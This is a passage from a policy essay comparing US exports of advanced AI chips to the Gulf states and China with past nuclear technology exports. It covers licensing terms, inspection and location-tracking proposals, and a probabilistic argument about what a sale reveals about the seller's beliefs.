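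Officials stopped enforcing the rule but never formally repealed it. The law firm Covington's guide *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department still uses the rule's worldwide licence requirement to control exports of the strongest chips to the Emirates. The department had not published its promised replacement by July 2026.

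### The campus and the missing chips

Two days after the announcement, Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus that would use 5 gigawatts of power, starting with 1 gigawatt. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, Tahnoon bin Zayed, would lead the work with American partners.

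The finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' present demand, or roughly what Barakah supplies, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would hold about 1.75 million, or 35 times the number of weaker H200s in the Diffusion Rule's basic national allowance.

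In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications, and the government can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies must still obey export controls. Eisenhower's officials offered reactors to friendly countries partly to keep Moscow from offering them first, and the reasoning behind the chip programme is similar, with China as the rival.

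The chips came slowly. Washington approved some exports to the Emirates in October 2025, after the Emirates pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, as Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports* reported. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips each. G42 had wanted 100,000 a year. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, so its licence covered about 6 percent of that number.

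By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch", and nobody had published its size. Humain received at least some chips in December 2025. No public total exists for either country, so it is impossible to say how much computing power the licences have added.

Iranian drones and missiles have since hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened the campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Emirates would replace the single site with smaller, fortified ones. Work on the original campus continued, however, and in December a G42 subsidiary announced that it had finished two buildings there for the first 200 megawatts (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). At the earlier rate, they would hold about 70,000 Blackwell chips, twice the number G42 could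 buy under its November 2025 licence.

### The Emirates' new status

By then G42 no longer needed that licence. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the Emirates into a group of favoured trading partners. The Emirati government, G42, the related company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, may now receive advanced chips in the country without a licence. Other companies can apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days.

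The bureau gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), citing decades of cooperation against Iran, Emirati support in the recent war, and investment in the United States it valued at over $1 trillion. It also praised Emirati export controls and said an American export control officer works in the country. The approvals for G42 and Core42 end on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau extends them. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.

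Exporters still need a licence to supply a Chinese company's Emirati branch, or to supply chips for training models that they know will serve Chinese military intelligence. But the chip rule's approval covers the Emirati defence ministry and armed forces, whereas the nuclear agreement forbids "any military purpose".

Saudi Arabia got nothing comparable to the Emirates' new status. Semafor noted in *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) that not even Israel has it. The difference between the two Gulf states is hard to explain by technology, since the same chips could reach China from either. The Emirates had backed the war against Iran, promised large investments, and spent years lobbying for the change.

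### The terms side by side

| | Emirati nuclear agreement, 2009 | Saudi nuclear agreement, 2026 | Chip licences for G42 and Humain, 2025 | Emirati chip rule, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 30 years; the main controls last as long as the goods are usable | 30 years | Not published | To April 2027 for G42 and Core42; no end date for the others |
| Inspection | IAEA, across the country, with the Additional Protocol | IAEA, across the country; extra powers only at sites of cooperation | Security and reporting duties, details not published | No routine inspections in the rule |
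| Re-export | Only with American consent | Only with American consent | Not published | American export rules still apply |
| Military use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not published | Open to the Emirati armed forces |
| Operator | An Emirati company part-owned by KEPCO runs Barakah | No power reactor yet; Americans might run an enrichment plant | G42 and Humain | Emirati agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies |
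| After a breach | Supplies stop; the United States may demand its goods back | The United States may demand its goods back after a nuclear test or a safeguards violation | Commerce can revoke the licence; other terms not published | Penalties under export law; no right to the chips' return |
| Congress | 90-day review | 90-day review | No review | No review, and no public comment period |

The public knows which Emirati buyers are approved, when G42's approval ends, and the maximum number of chips in the November 2025 licences, but not what security those licences required, what the companies had to report, or whether anyone checked. The U.S. Department of Commerce promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* without describing them. The Saudi nuclear deal also includes secret letters, but members of Congress could read them, and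 the deal's main text is public.

The law requires a written risk assessment for a nuclear agreement, but it did not require one for the chips. Officials could therefore lift the licence requirement without stating how likely they thought China was to benefit.

The United States has no right to demand the chips back, which is odd because they would be much easier to return than a used reactor. Instead, Washington has put an expiry date on G42's permission to buy them. If the company does not become American by then, the government can stop further sales, but G42 would keep the chips it already has.

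### The case for the chip deals and the case against

Supporters of the sales want the Gulf's money and cheap energy to build up American technology instead of China's. The Gulf states can pay for very large data centres, and before the war the Emirates could connect a 100-megawatt one in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Emirates also promised to match their own data-centre spending with investment in the United States. If American companies run much of the new capacity, Washington may gain more influence over the region's AI than it would by refusing to sell.

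The argument that a rival will sell if the United States refuses is currently weaker for chips than for reactors. Rosatom can build a reactor as good as an American one for most buyers' purposes. Huawei's chips cannot yet replace Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and China itself is short of good chips. American officials could therefore have asked the Gulf states for more, although this advantage may shrink as Chinese chips improve.

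Critics of the Emirati rule worry most about China. Some American officials were concerned about G42's reported ties to Huawei, and intelligence agencies had warned about the Emirates' wider relations with China. According to Just Security's analysis, the old licences limited remote access from China, and those limits disappeared with the licences. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has since restored part of the protection.

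According to the analysis, Washington also gave up its leverage without getting new security commitments in return. The Emirates' matching investments bring in money but do nothing to prevent diversion, so they do not contradict this. The promise that American investors will own most of G42 might do more, because Washington can supervise American owners more easily. But G42 received its approval before making this change and has until April 2027 to complete it.

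Before the November 2025 licences, G42's owner, Tahnoon bin Zayed, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. Because the president's family may have gained from a favourable decision, the licences are poor evidence of what American officials thought about the risk. The purchase does not prove that anyone traded chips for the investment, and the Emirates' help against Iran would give any administration a reason to reward them.

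The war has raised a different objection, that data centres in the Gulf are vulnerable to attack. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the Emirates were offline from early March 2026 until at least July. Just Security's analysis estimates that a six-month construction delay, 10 percent higher building costs and modest war insurance would make an Emirati data centre less profitable than an American one. The licensing decision gave the Emirates access to the chips, but companies still have to decide whether to run them within range of Iranian missiles.

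## Where chips resemble nuclear exports and where they differ

In the Gulf, the United States supplied nuclear technology and AI chips to the same governments under very different rules. Whether the rules should be closer depends on how alike the exports are, and people in the AI industry disagree sharply on this. On 20 January 2026, five days after the H200 rule appeared, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia about the remark, and Huang called the comparison "lunacy".

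Chips are better compared with the reactors, fuel and processing plants in the earlier cases than with bombs. Huang was right that a chip is not a bomb, but the research reactor that Canada supplied to India as aid was not a bomb either. How closely chips resemble these exports varies by feature.

### Who compares chips with uranium

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that governments treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Each export licence would name the chips and their recipient, owners would report resales and moves, and officials would check the chips' locations against the records. The proposal aimed mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states. Its authors expected the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that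 might give one of them lasting dominance, and they hoped China would guard its own chips out of self-interest. Their uranium comparison therefore supports tracking chips more strongly than it supports refusing to sell them to China.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) borrows from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program. It proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with poorer countries, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments. O'Keefe warned that a country might take the shared chips and models and then leave, a risk the Non-Proliferation Treaty also faces. Washington has adopted only part of this plan. In the Gulf, it traded chips mainly for investment and security promises, not for rules on how the buyers develop AI.

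Amodei was concerned about China itself. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, he argued in an essay that the United States had no reason to give Chinese AI a "giant boost" while China was several years behind in mass-producing chips. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and would gain from a ban. But Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, so he was criticising one of his own backers.

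### Scarcity and substitutes

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the main case against the analogy. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. It argues that plutonium and enriched uranium met that condition and that AI has no equivalent. Chips come closest, but people already smuggle them, and other countries will learn to make them.

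The nuclear past was less tidy than this account suggests. India mined its own uranium, and reactors produce plutonium, so suppliers mostly controlled machinery and know-how. They also competed with each other. France supplied the reactor that Israel could not get from the United States on acceptable terms, and West Germany supplied the plants that American companies could not sell to Brazil.

Advanced chips have fewer sources than reactors. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The most advanced chips depend on two companies, TSMC and ASML. Refusing to sell chips can therefore deny a buyer more than refusing to sell a reactor usually did. A sale also gives the buyer more that it could not have got elsewhere, which raises *d*, the increase in the chance of harm that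 the seller should expect.

Huang told Patel that China already had enough chips to be dangerous. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" and that China's abundant electricity lets it make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Patel replied that Huawei's 910C had a half to a third of the H200's performance. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for a complete ban, says that Chinese production is severely constrained. Prices on the unofficial market support the critics, since Chinese buyers would hardly have paid three times the previous year's price for H200 servers in October 2026 if local substitutes had been plentiful.

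Huang has a stronger point about the future. He says China "can eventually make" the chip, according to dev.ua. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, points in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* to a $47 billion Chinese investment fund launched in May 2024 to help make the country self-sufficient. He also argues that controls on computing power fail unless governments keep extending them to more of the digital economy. The November 2026 rule on rented chips was one such extension. If China catches up, an American sale will add little to its abilities and *d* will fall, but a seller deciding now has to consider the years before that happens.

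Chips are also less dangerous than reactors in that they give the buyer less expertise. India's engineers learned how to run a nuclear programme by building and operating CIRUS, and Iran kept some of the specialists whom the Shah had sent abroad. A company that buys an H200 learns very little about how to make one. Chipmaking equipment is the chip trade's closest equivalent to a fuel-cycle plant, because it lets the buyer produce the scarce item itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The nuclear record supports giving those controls priority over controls on chips.

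### How close a chip is to the harm

A government with a power reactor still had to build a reprocessing plant before it could make a bomb from the used fuel. That took years and gave other governments time to notice. American officials stopped South Korea at this stage. AI chips need no comparable step before military use. Servers that answer customers' questions for a bank can help an army choose targets the same day.

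A single military use of a chip does much less damage than a nuclear bomb. According to AI Frontiers, the most common military uses will probably be things like decision support, and even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the advantages of AI are incremental. Patel gave hacking as an example of a more harmful use. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos Preview from the public because the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. A rival that trained a similar model could use it for attacks. With more chips it could run more copies, and Patel thought a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand.

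In the inequality, chips therefore tend to have a higher *d* and a lower *C* than reactors. Suppose a reactor sale raises the chance of a 1,000-unit loss to the seller by one percentage point, and a chip sale raises the chance of a 20-unit loss by 50 points. The expected loss is 10 units in both cases, but the chip seller should expect some harm to happen, and it may be too gradual for anyone to trace to the sale. *C* could be as high as for a bomb if the harm were severe enough, such as an AI-designed pandemic, although people disagree about how likely that is.

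Chips also have many more ordinary uses than nuclear exports. Huang said at Stanford University that a billion people had Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommended them to his family, but added, "I don’t advocate atomic bombs to anybody" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). Most of those people own graphics cards for ordinary computers, which Washington is not trying to keep from China. But his general point is sound, and O'Keefe, who supports controls, concedes that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

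Wide civilian use of chips raises *G*, the seller's gain, and means that refusing to sell does more harm to the buyer's economy. It does not make the buyer's army less likely to use the chips, and it makes such use harder to spot. In Iran, a real need for medical isotopes gave the government a civilian reason to enrich uranium to 20 percent.

### Decades for a reactor, years for a chip

A power reactor sold today may still be making plutonium in forty years. A chip keeps working too, but better ones soon outclass it. Suppose that each year's best chip improves at a rate that doubles performance every two years. After *t* years, an old chip has this fraction of a new one's performance:

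2^(−*t*/2)

The loss is faster when the buyer stops buying while its rival continues. In the table, the buyer gets 100,000 of the best chips once, while the rival buys 100,000 of the best chips then and every year after. The last column shows the plutonium in the used fuel of a large power reactor, at 200 kilograms a year.

| Years since the sale | One old chip compared with a new one | Buyer's stock compared with its rival's | Plutonium made by one reactor |
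|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 23% | 400 kg |
| 4 | 25% | 9% | 800 kg |
| 6 | 12.5% | 4% | 1,200 kg |
| 10 | 3% | 1% | 2,000 kg |

After ten years the reactor has made enough plutonium for 250 bombs by the IAEA's measure, while the chips amount to about 1 percent of the rival's computing power. The two-year doubling is an assumption. Huang told Patel that manufacturing alone improves chips by about 25 percent a year, and at that rate a four-year-old chip would still have 41 percent of a new one's performance.

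A mistaken sale of chips does less harm than a mistaken sale of a reactor because chips become outdated quickly. In the example of the Shah's Iran, a 2 percent yearly chance of a hostile takeover added up to 55 percent over a reactor's forty years. Over five years, a generous estimate of how long a chip stays close to the best available, it adds up to less than 10 percent. If a seller begins to distrust a buyer, stopping deliveries also has more effect with chips, because the buyer's position weakens within a few years. But this works only if deliveries stop. A buyer allowed as many chips as its rival every year, always two years behind the best, would settle at half its rival's computing power.

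Ageing also matters less if the danger depends on what a chip can do rather than on how it compares with newer ones. An H200 does as much arithmetic in its fifth year as in its first, and better software lets it do more with that arithmetic. Huang told Patel that improved methods could multiply performance by ten. He also said that developers had trained most current models on the generation that includes the H100 and H200, and that a country with cheap electricity can afford to run old, inefficient chips. Ageing therefore reduces the risk that China will use exported chips to overtake the United States, but the risk that somebody will use them to build a model able to design a pathogen may grow as methods improve.

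A trained model, the chips' most important product, outlasts the chips that produced it, just as the plutonium that CIRUS made outlasted the reactor. Unlike plutonium, the model can be copied as often as its owner likes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, lists this among the risks with no direct nuclear parallel. A government that got every chip back would not necessarily get back the models the buyer had trained on them.

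### How many chips are dangerous?

Inspectors can judge a loss of plutonium against the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms, but there is no agreed equivalent for computing power. The limits in American rules vary widely. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let most countries import about 66 times as much computing power as a data centre may now rent to Chinese customers before the November 2026 rule applies. Officials chose these two limits for different purposes, and a seller cannot use either to work out how many chips make a disaster possible.

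Without a set quantity of chips that counts as dangerous, every sale can look too small to matter, and a government can approve a large total in small steps. Huang told Patel that China had long since passed any threshold that should worry Americans. If such a threshold exists and he is right about where it lies, further sales add no danger. Patel answered that there is no threshold and that every additional chip helps a little. AI Frontiers' claim that AI's value rises by degrees supports Patel, although the essay uses it to argue against nuclear-style controls. If the benefit to a buyer rises gradually, so does the harm a sale can do, and China's existing stock is not a reason to stop counting new sales.

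The Next Frontier's *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, which Hatz co-wrote, describes the lack of a "weapons-grade" level for AI as a serious obstacle to any bargain like Eisenhower's. A seller cannot easily offer the safe kind and withhold the dangerous kind if nobody can tell them apart. The series suggests that governments and developers agree in advance on which dangerous abilities to test for and what they will do if a model shows them. Such tests would limit what a developer may do with its chips, but an exporter could not use them to decide how many to ship.

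The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, thinks people exaggerate how clear the nuclear line was. Most proliferation crises, she writes, "centered around opposing views of where the line is", and governments settled the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation. India's "peaceful" explosion and the long dispute over whether the right to nuclear energy includes enrichment fit her account. On her view, AI lacks a clear line partly because governments have not yet negotiated one, and critics should not treat its absence as proof that the two technologies cannot be compared.

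The negotiators of the nuclear thresholds could, however, base them partly on physics. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, which better designs can reduce only within limits. The computing power needed for a given result has no comparably well-understood minimum, and it keeps falling as methods improve. Governments could agree on a threshold for chips, but they would have to revise it often.

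Hatz agrees that the differences are large but defends the comparison. The works in the review use nuclear history to describe strategic rivalry more precisely, to learn which policies will fail for AI, and to make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. None of these uses requires chips to behave like uranium, although a country copying a treaty would need a much closer match.

### Inspecting use and switching it off

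IAEA inspectors can check a state's fuel against its records, and the fuel carries evidence of how operators used the reactor, as the Canadians found at CIRUS in 1968. Inspectors can count chips too, but Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Even if inspectors found every chip in its rack, they would not know what the chips had computed.

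The review also cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker (2023), who concluded that governments could make checks on AI about as manageable as some successful nuclear ones if they focused on hardware and developed the methods early. O'Keefe is less sure, writing that nuclear inspection took decades to evolve and that nobody yet knows whether AI inspection is possible at an acceptable cost. Until someone shows that it is, chip sellers should rely less on promises of civilian use than reactor sellers can with IAEA inspections.

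Remote access can raise or lower the risk, depending on who runs the data centre. Nuclear sellers had to hand over the reactor to supply its full benefits, and nobody can extract plutonium from a foreign reactor over a network. A chip owner can keep the chips and sell only their use. A careful American company that does this can check its customers, watch for large training runs and close an account the same day. The nearest nuclear precedent is Moscow's practice of supplying fuel and taking it back, but an American-run data centre gives the supplier closer control. If the owner is a company in South-East Asia that does little to check its customers, renting becomes a way around the export rules. Even a careful owner cannot recover a model that the customer has already downloaded.

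Sellers lose most of this control once they have sold a chip. A reactor that needs imported fuel gives its supplier some influence for decades, as India's Tarapur plant gave Washington, whereas an H200 needs only electricity and maintenance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested restoring some influence by building chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new electronic authorisation, which would be more direct than anything nuclear suppliers had. But a buyer would have to trust Washington not to switch off the buyer's banks or hospitals during a quarrel, and fear of that would strengthen China's case for using Huawei.

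### What location checks could supply

A less drastic proposal is to make chips report where they are. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines methods for doing this as a response to large-scale smuggling. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use one of these methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By mid-November senators were considering it for the annual defence bill.

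The strictest method in the bill would have a chip signal its location when it comes online. The simplest technique relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 5 thousandths of a second, the signal can have covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away. China's southernmost province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. A smuggler could still extract the secret code from the chip and put it in a device near Singapore, so the method also depends on chips that resist tampering.

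The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. A company that wants to avoid a legal requirement has a reason to sound more doubtful in public.

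The bill would let the Commerce Department choose the method and would not require the strictest one. Site inspections or statements from the companies could satisfy it. Relying on the buyer's statements would resemble the terms Canada offered in 1960, under which India would have kept the records and inspected itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, while nuclear inspectors can arrive at random or with little notice. An owner who knew the date of an audit could borrow chips to replace any that were missing. Commerce would also have up to a year to impose the first requirements. If performance doubles every two years, chips exported on the day the bill passed would lose about 29 percent of their value relative to new ones in that year.

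Even a perfect location check would do only part of an inspector's job. It could help a small enforcement staff decide where to look by showing that a chip licensed for Malaysia was in China or had stopped responding, but it could not show who was renting the chip or what they were computing. It would miss the many chips already sold without the feature, unless their makers could add it through a software update. Chips in storage, like the H200s that piled up in Hong Kong, send no signal because they haven't been switched on.

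The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of Hendrycks's centre, argues that location checks would let Washington approve more exports, since officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and widespread smuggling. The argument is persuasive for countries such as the Emirates and Malaysia, where a main worry is that chips will leave the country, but much weaker for licensed sales to China. If Tencent legally bought an H200, the chip's location signal would confirm only that it was in China, as the licence allowed. The Chinese army could still be using it over a network.

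## What a sale shows about the seller's beliefs

American officials have said little about how much harm they expect from the chips they license, so commentators have tried to infer it from the sales. *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*, an August 2025 article in Transformer, attributes the government's willingness to sell partly to disbelief that AI will transform the world soon. It argues that David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, "clearly does not believe" it will, and concedes that export controls might make little sense if he is right. On this reading, a government that expected AI to overtake people within a few years would not sell its main rival the hardware to build it.

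In *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applied the same reasoning to the buyer. When Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, he wondered whether Chinese officials had concluded that accumulating chips would not lead to human-level AI. But he also suggested that Beijing might be protecting Huawei, getting chips on the black market, or worrying about hidden access built into Nvidia's products. Beijing's decision is consistent with several different beliefs, and a decision to sell might be too.

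### Does the policy depend on superintelligence?

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, gives a careful account of how beliefs about AI should shape chip policy. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the Biden administration introduced the chip controls, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will advance to superintelligence (AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself) or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to build the strongest models or waiting to imitate them. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. In the four where China is racing, their view of export controls is roughly this:

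| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is achievable | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them | Useless if China has good chips of its own; otherwise they buy time |
| AI progress levels off | Controls still slow China down | Controls help less and could even backfire |

A government's decision to sell chips depends at least as much on how easily it thinks China could match them as on whether it expects superintelligence. If it expects AI to level off, it should still restrict chips as long as China would find it hard to catch up. If it expects superintelligence but thinks China has good chips of its own, it has little reason to restrict them. So a government could sell chips even if it takes superintelligence seriously, or refuse to sell them even if it doesn't.

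People who cite the essay tend to keep only the question about superintelligence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that the 2022 controls rested on a belief that AI would keep improving as developers added data and computing power. It quotes Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, as saying "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. According to the commentary, a blockade made sense if superintelligence was a few years off and needed chips that only America had. But it says AI progress now "seems to have hit a wall", so the controls only shut American companies out of the largest chip market.

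That premise has not held up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best one eighteen months earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites this result alongside the software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found.

The Brookings commentary also argues that if Chinese chips are good enough, American sales add little to the danger no matter how close superintelligence is. It notes that the Chinese company Zhipu used only Chinese chips to build a model with coding abilities similar to those of American models.

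Sullivan doesn't base his opposition to relaxing the chip controls on superintelligence. In a later essay, *The Tech High Ground* (2026), he describes the contest with China as one with "no end date", spread over computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He still thinks that relaxing the controls would throw away one of America's most decisive advantages. Supporting a ban, like making a sale, doesn't prove what someone believes about superintelligence.

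### The officials' own reasons

The officials who supported the sales gave other reasons. In July 2025 Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should take market share from Huawei but should not sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). That September Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that American exports slow the progress of Chinese companies such as Huawei by taking revenue from them. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) contrasts his view with that of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said that even older American chips help Chinese developers improve their models.

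*The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that officials made a similar case for the H200. They expected sales to be too low to matter. They also planned to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips but "hooked" on American technology, much as Commerce Secretary Lutnick had hoped with the H20.

These officials were claiming that *d*, the added chance of harm in the inequality, was close to zero or even negative. Their claim concerned only this sale, so they could have made it whatever they thought about superintelligence. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes, points out that the United States managed technology exports in much the same way for decades, letting customers buy products somewhat behind the leading edge. On his account, the H200 decision was a return to old practice, which required no particular view of AI.

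Some of the administration's behaviour doesn't fit its stated reasons. Axios observed that it was trying to win market share for American chips while taking part of the sellers' revenue, which the companies could have used to build faster. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, told Albergotti that the administration could not call AI a "march-or-die race" while "arming that very enemy".

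The theory that selling H200s would weaken Huawei was also in doubt almost at once. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported that four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips", and was no longer sure that the plan would work. The Commerce Department still issued its rule a month later. By then the case for the rule was much weaker if its only aim was to weaken Huawei, though Washington also gave up little by approving chips that China might not accept.

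### What a sale proves

The earlier inequality had a government selling when its gain, *G*, was greater than *d* × *C*, where *C* was what the harm would cost the seller. That cost depends on the size of the whole loss, *L*, and on the share of it that the seller counts as its own, *s*. A government therefore sells when

*G* > *s* × *d* × *L*

An outsider who sees the sale learns only that the product on the right is smaller than the gain. Suppose the sale is worth 10 billion dollars to the seller, and the harm would be a loss of 5 trillion dollars. If the seller counts all of the loss as its own, so that *s* is 1, it must think that

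*d* < 10 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2 percent

If it counts only a twentieth of the loss, so that *s* is 0.05, the limit is much higher:

*d* < 10 ÷ (0.05 × 5,000) = 4 percent

The second seller may think the sale twenty times as dangerous as the first does, and both sign the same contract.

Governments can have a low *s* for ordinary reasons. The harm falls mainly on other countries, and it may also come after the present leaders have left office or fall on a different department from the one that wants the sale. For example, a trade ministry may want a sale but would not have to pay for a resulting war.

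A sale also shows little about how dangerous the seller thinks the technology is in general, because *d* is only the chance that the sale adds. A government might believe that AI has a 20 percent chance of causing the 5-trillion-dollar loss even without the sale, and that selling chips would raise this to 20.1 percent. The increase amounts to an expected loss of 5 billion dollars, so the government would sell the chips for the 10 billion, even though it believed AI was extremely dangerous. Officials who say that China will get the computing power anyway are making this kind of argument.

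### How far a sale should change an observer's mind

A sale can still be some evidence that the seller was unworried. How much depends on how often worried governments sell too.

Suppose 100 governments are each considering a risky sale. Fifty think the sale adds little danger, and fifty are worried about it. Of the unworried fifty, 45 sell, and the other five drop out over price or politics. If 30 of the worried governments also sell, 45 of the 75 sales, or 60 percent, come from unworried governments. An observer who sees a sale should then raise the probability that the seller is unworried only from 50 to 60 percent. But if just five of the worried governments sell, 45 of the 50 sales come from unworried ones, and the observer should raise it to 90 percent.

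A refusal can be more informative than a sale. In the version where 30 worried governments sell, 20 of the 25 governments that refuse are worried. A refusal therefore raises an observer's confidence that the government was worried from 50 to 80 percent, a much larger change than a sale justifies.

The nuclear cases favour the figure of 60 percent. In most of them, someone in the seller's government had identified the danger before delivery. This was true of five cases involving reactors and laboratories. The American research reactors, Canada's CIRUS, the French Osirak reactor and Italy's hot cells for Iraq all went ahead, while France withdrew the graphite reactor for Iraq. Putting that rate of four in five, or 80 percent, into the example gives 53 percent. An observer would then learn almost nothing about the seller's beliefs from a reactor sale.

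The record is more mixed for fuel-cycle plants. The Soviet Union helped China at Lanzhou, France helped Israel, and West Germany sold plants to Brazil. But France gave up its contracts with South Korea and Pakistan, West Germany refused Brazil centrifuges, and the United States would not let American companies sell Brazil any such plants. Suppliers provided help or plants in three of these seven cases, or 43 percent, which gives a result of 68 percent.

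### The refusals nobody counted

These rates are probably too high. Historians studied India, Israel, Iraq, Pakistan and Iran because a sale happened and something alarming followed, and they had much less to write about when a worried government turned down a request.

Many refusals leave little trace. A buyer that expects a refusal may not ask, and officials may discourage a company from applying for a licence. Israel's 1956 request for an American heavy-water reactor ended quietly, and might have attracted little attention if Israel had not later got one from France.

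If worried governments had also turned down 20 requests for fuel-cycle plants that no historian recorded, they would have sold in 3 cases out of 27, or 11 percent. The probability in the example that the seller was unworried would then be 89 percent instead of 68. An observer who knew only the famous cases would underestimate how strong the evidence from a sale was.

On the other hand, the record may miss sales by worried governments, because nobody has had much reason to search the archives for doubts about a reactor sold to a country that never misused it. Fuhrmann's finding that concern about proliferation seldom decided who got civilian aid also suggests that governments did not often refuse ordinary aid out of fear. But the agreements he studied cover few fuel-cycle plants, the exports that governments most often refused out of fear.

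To estimate how often governments sell what they fear, a researcher would have to start from export requests, including refused ones, and find out what officials thought of each before they decided. The Commerce Department's files on chip licences could supply such a sample if the department ever opened them. Until then, one well-documented nuclear case is enough to show that governments sometimes sell what they fear, but the nuclear cases can't show how often.

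### Whose belief?

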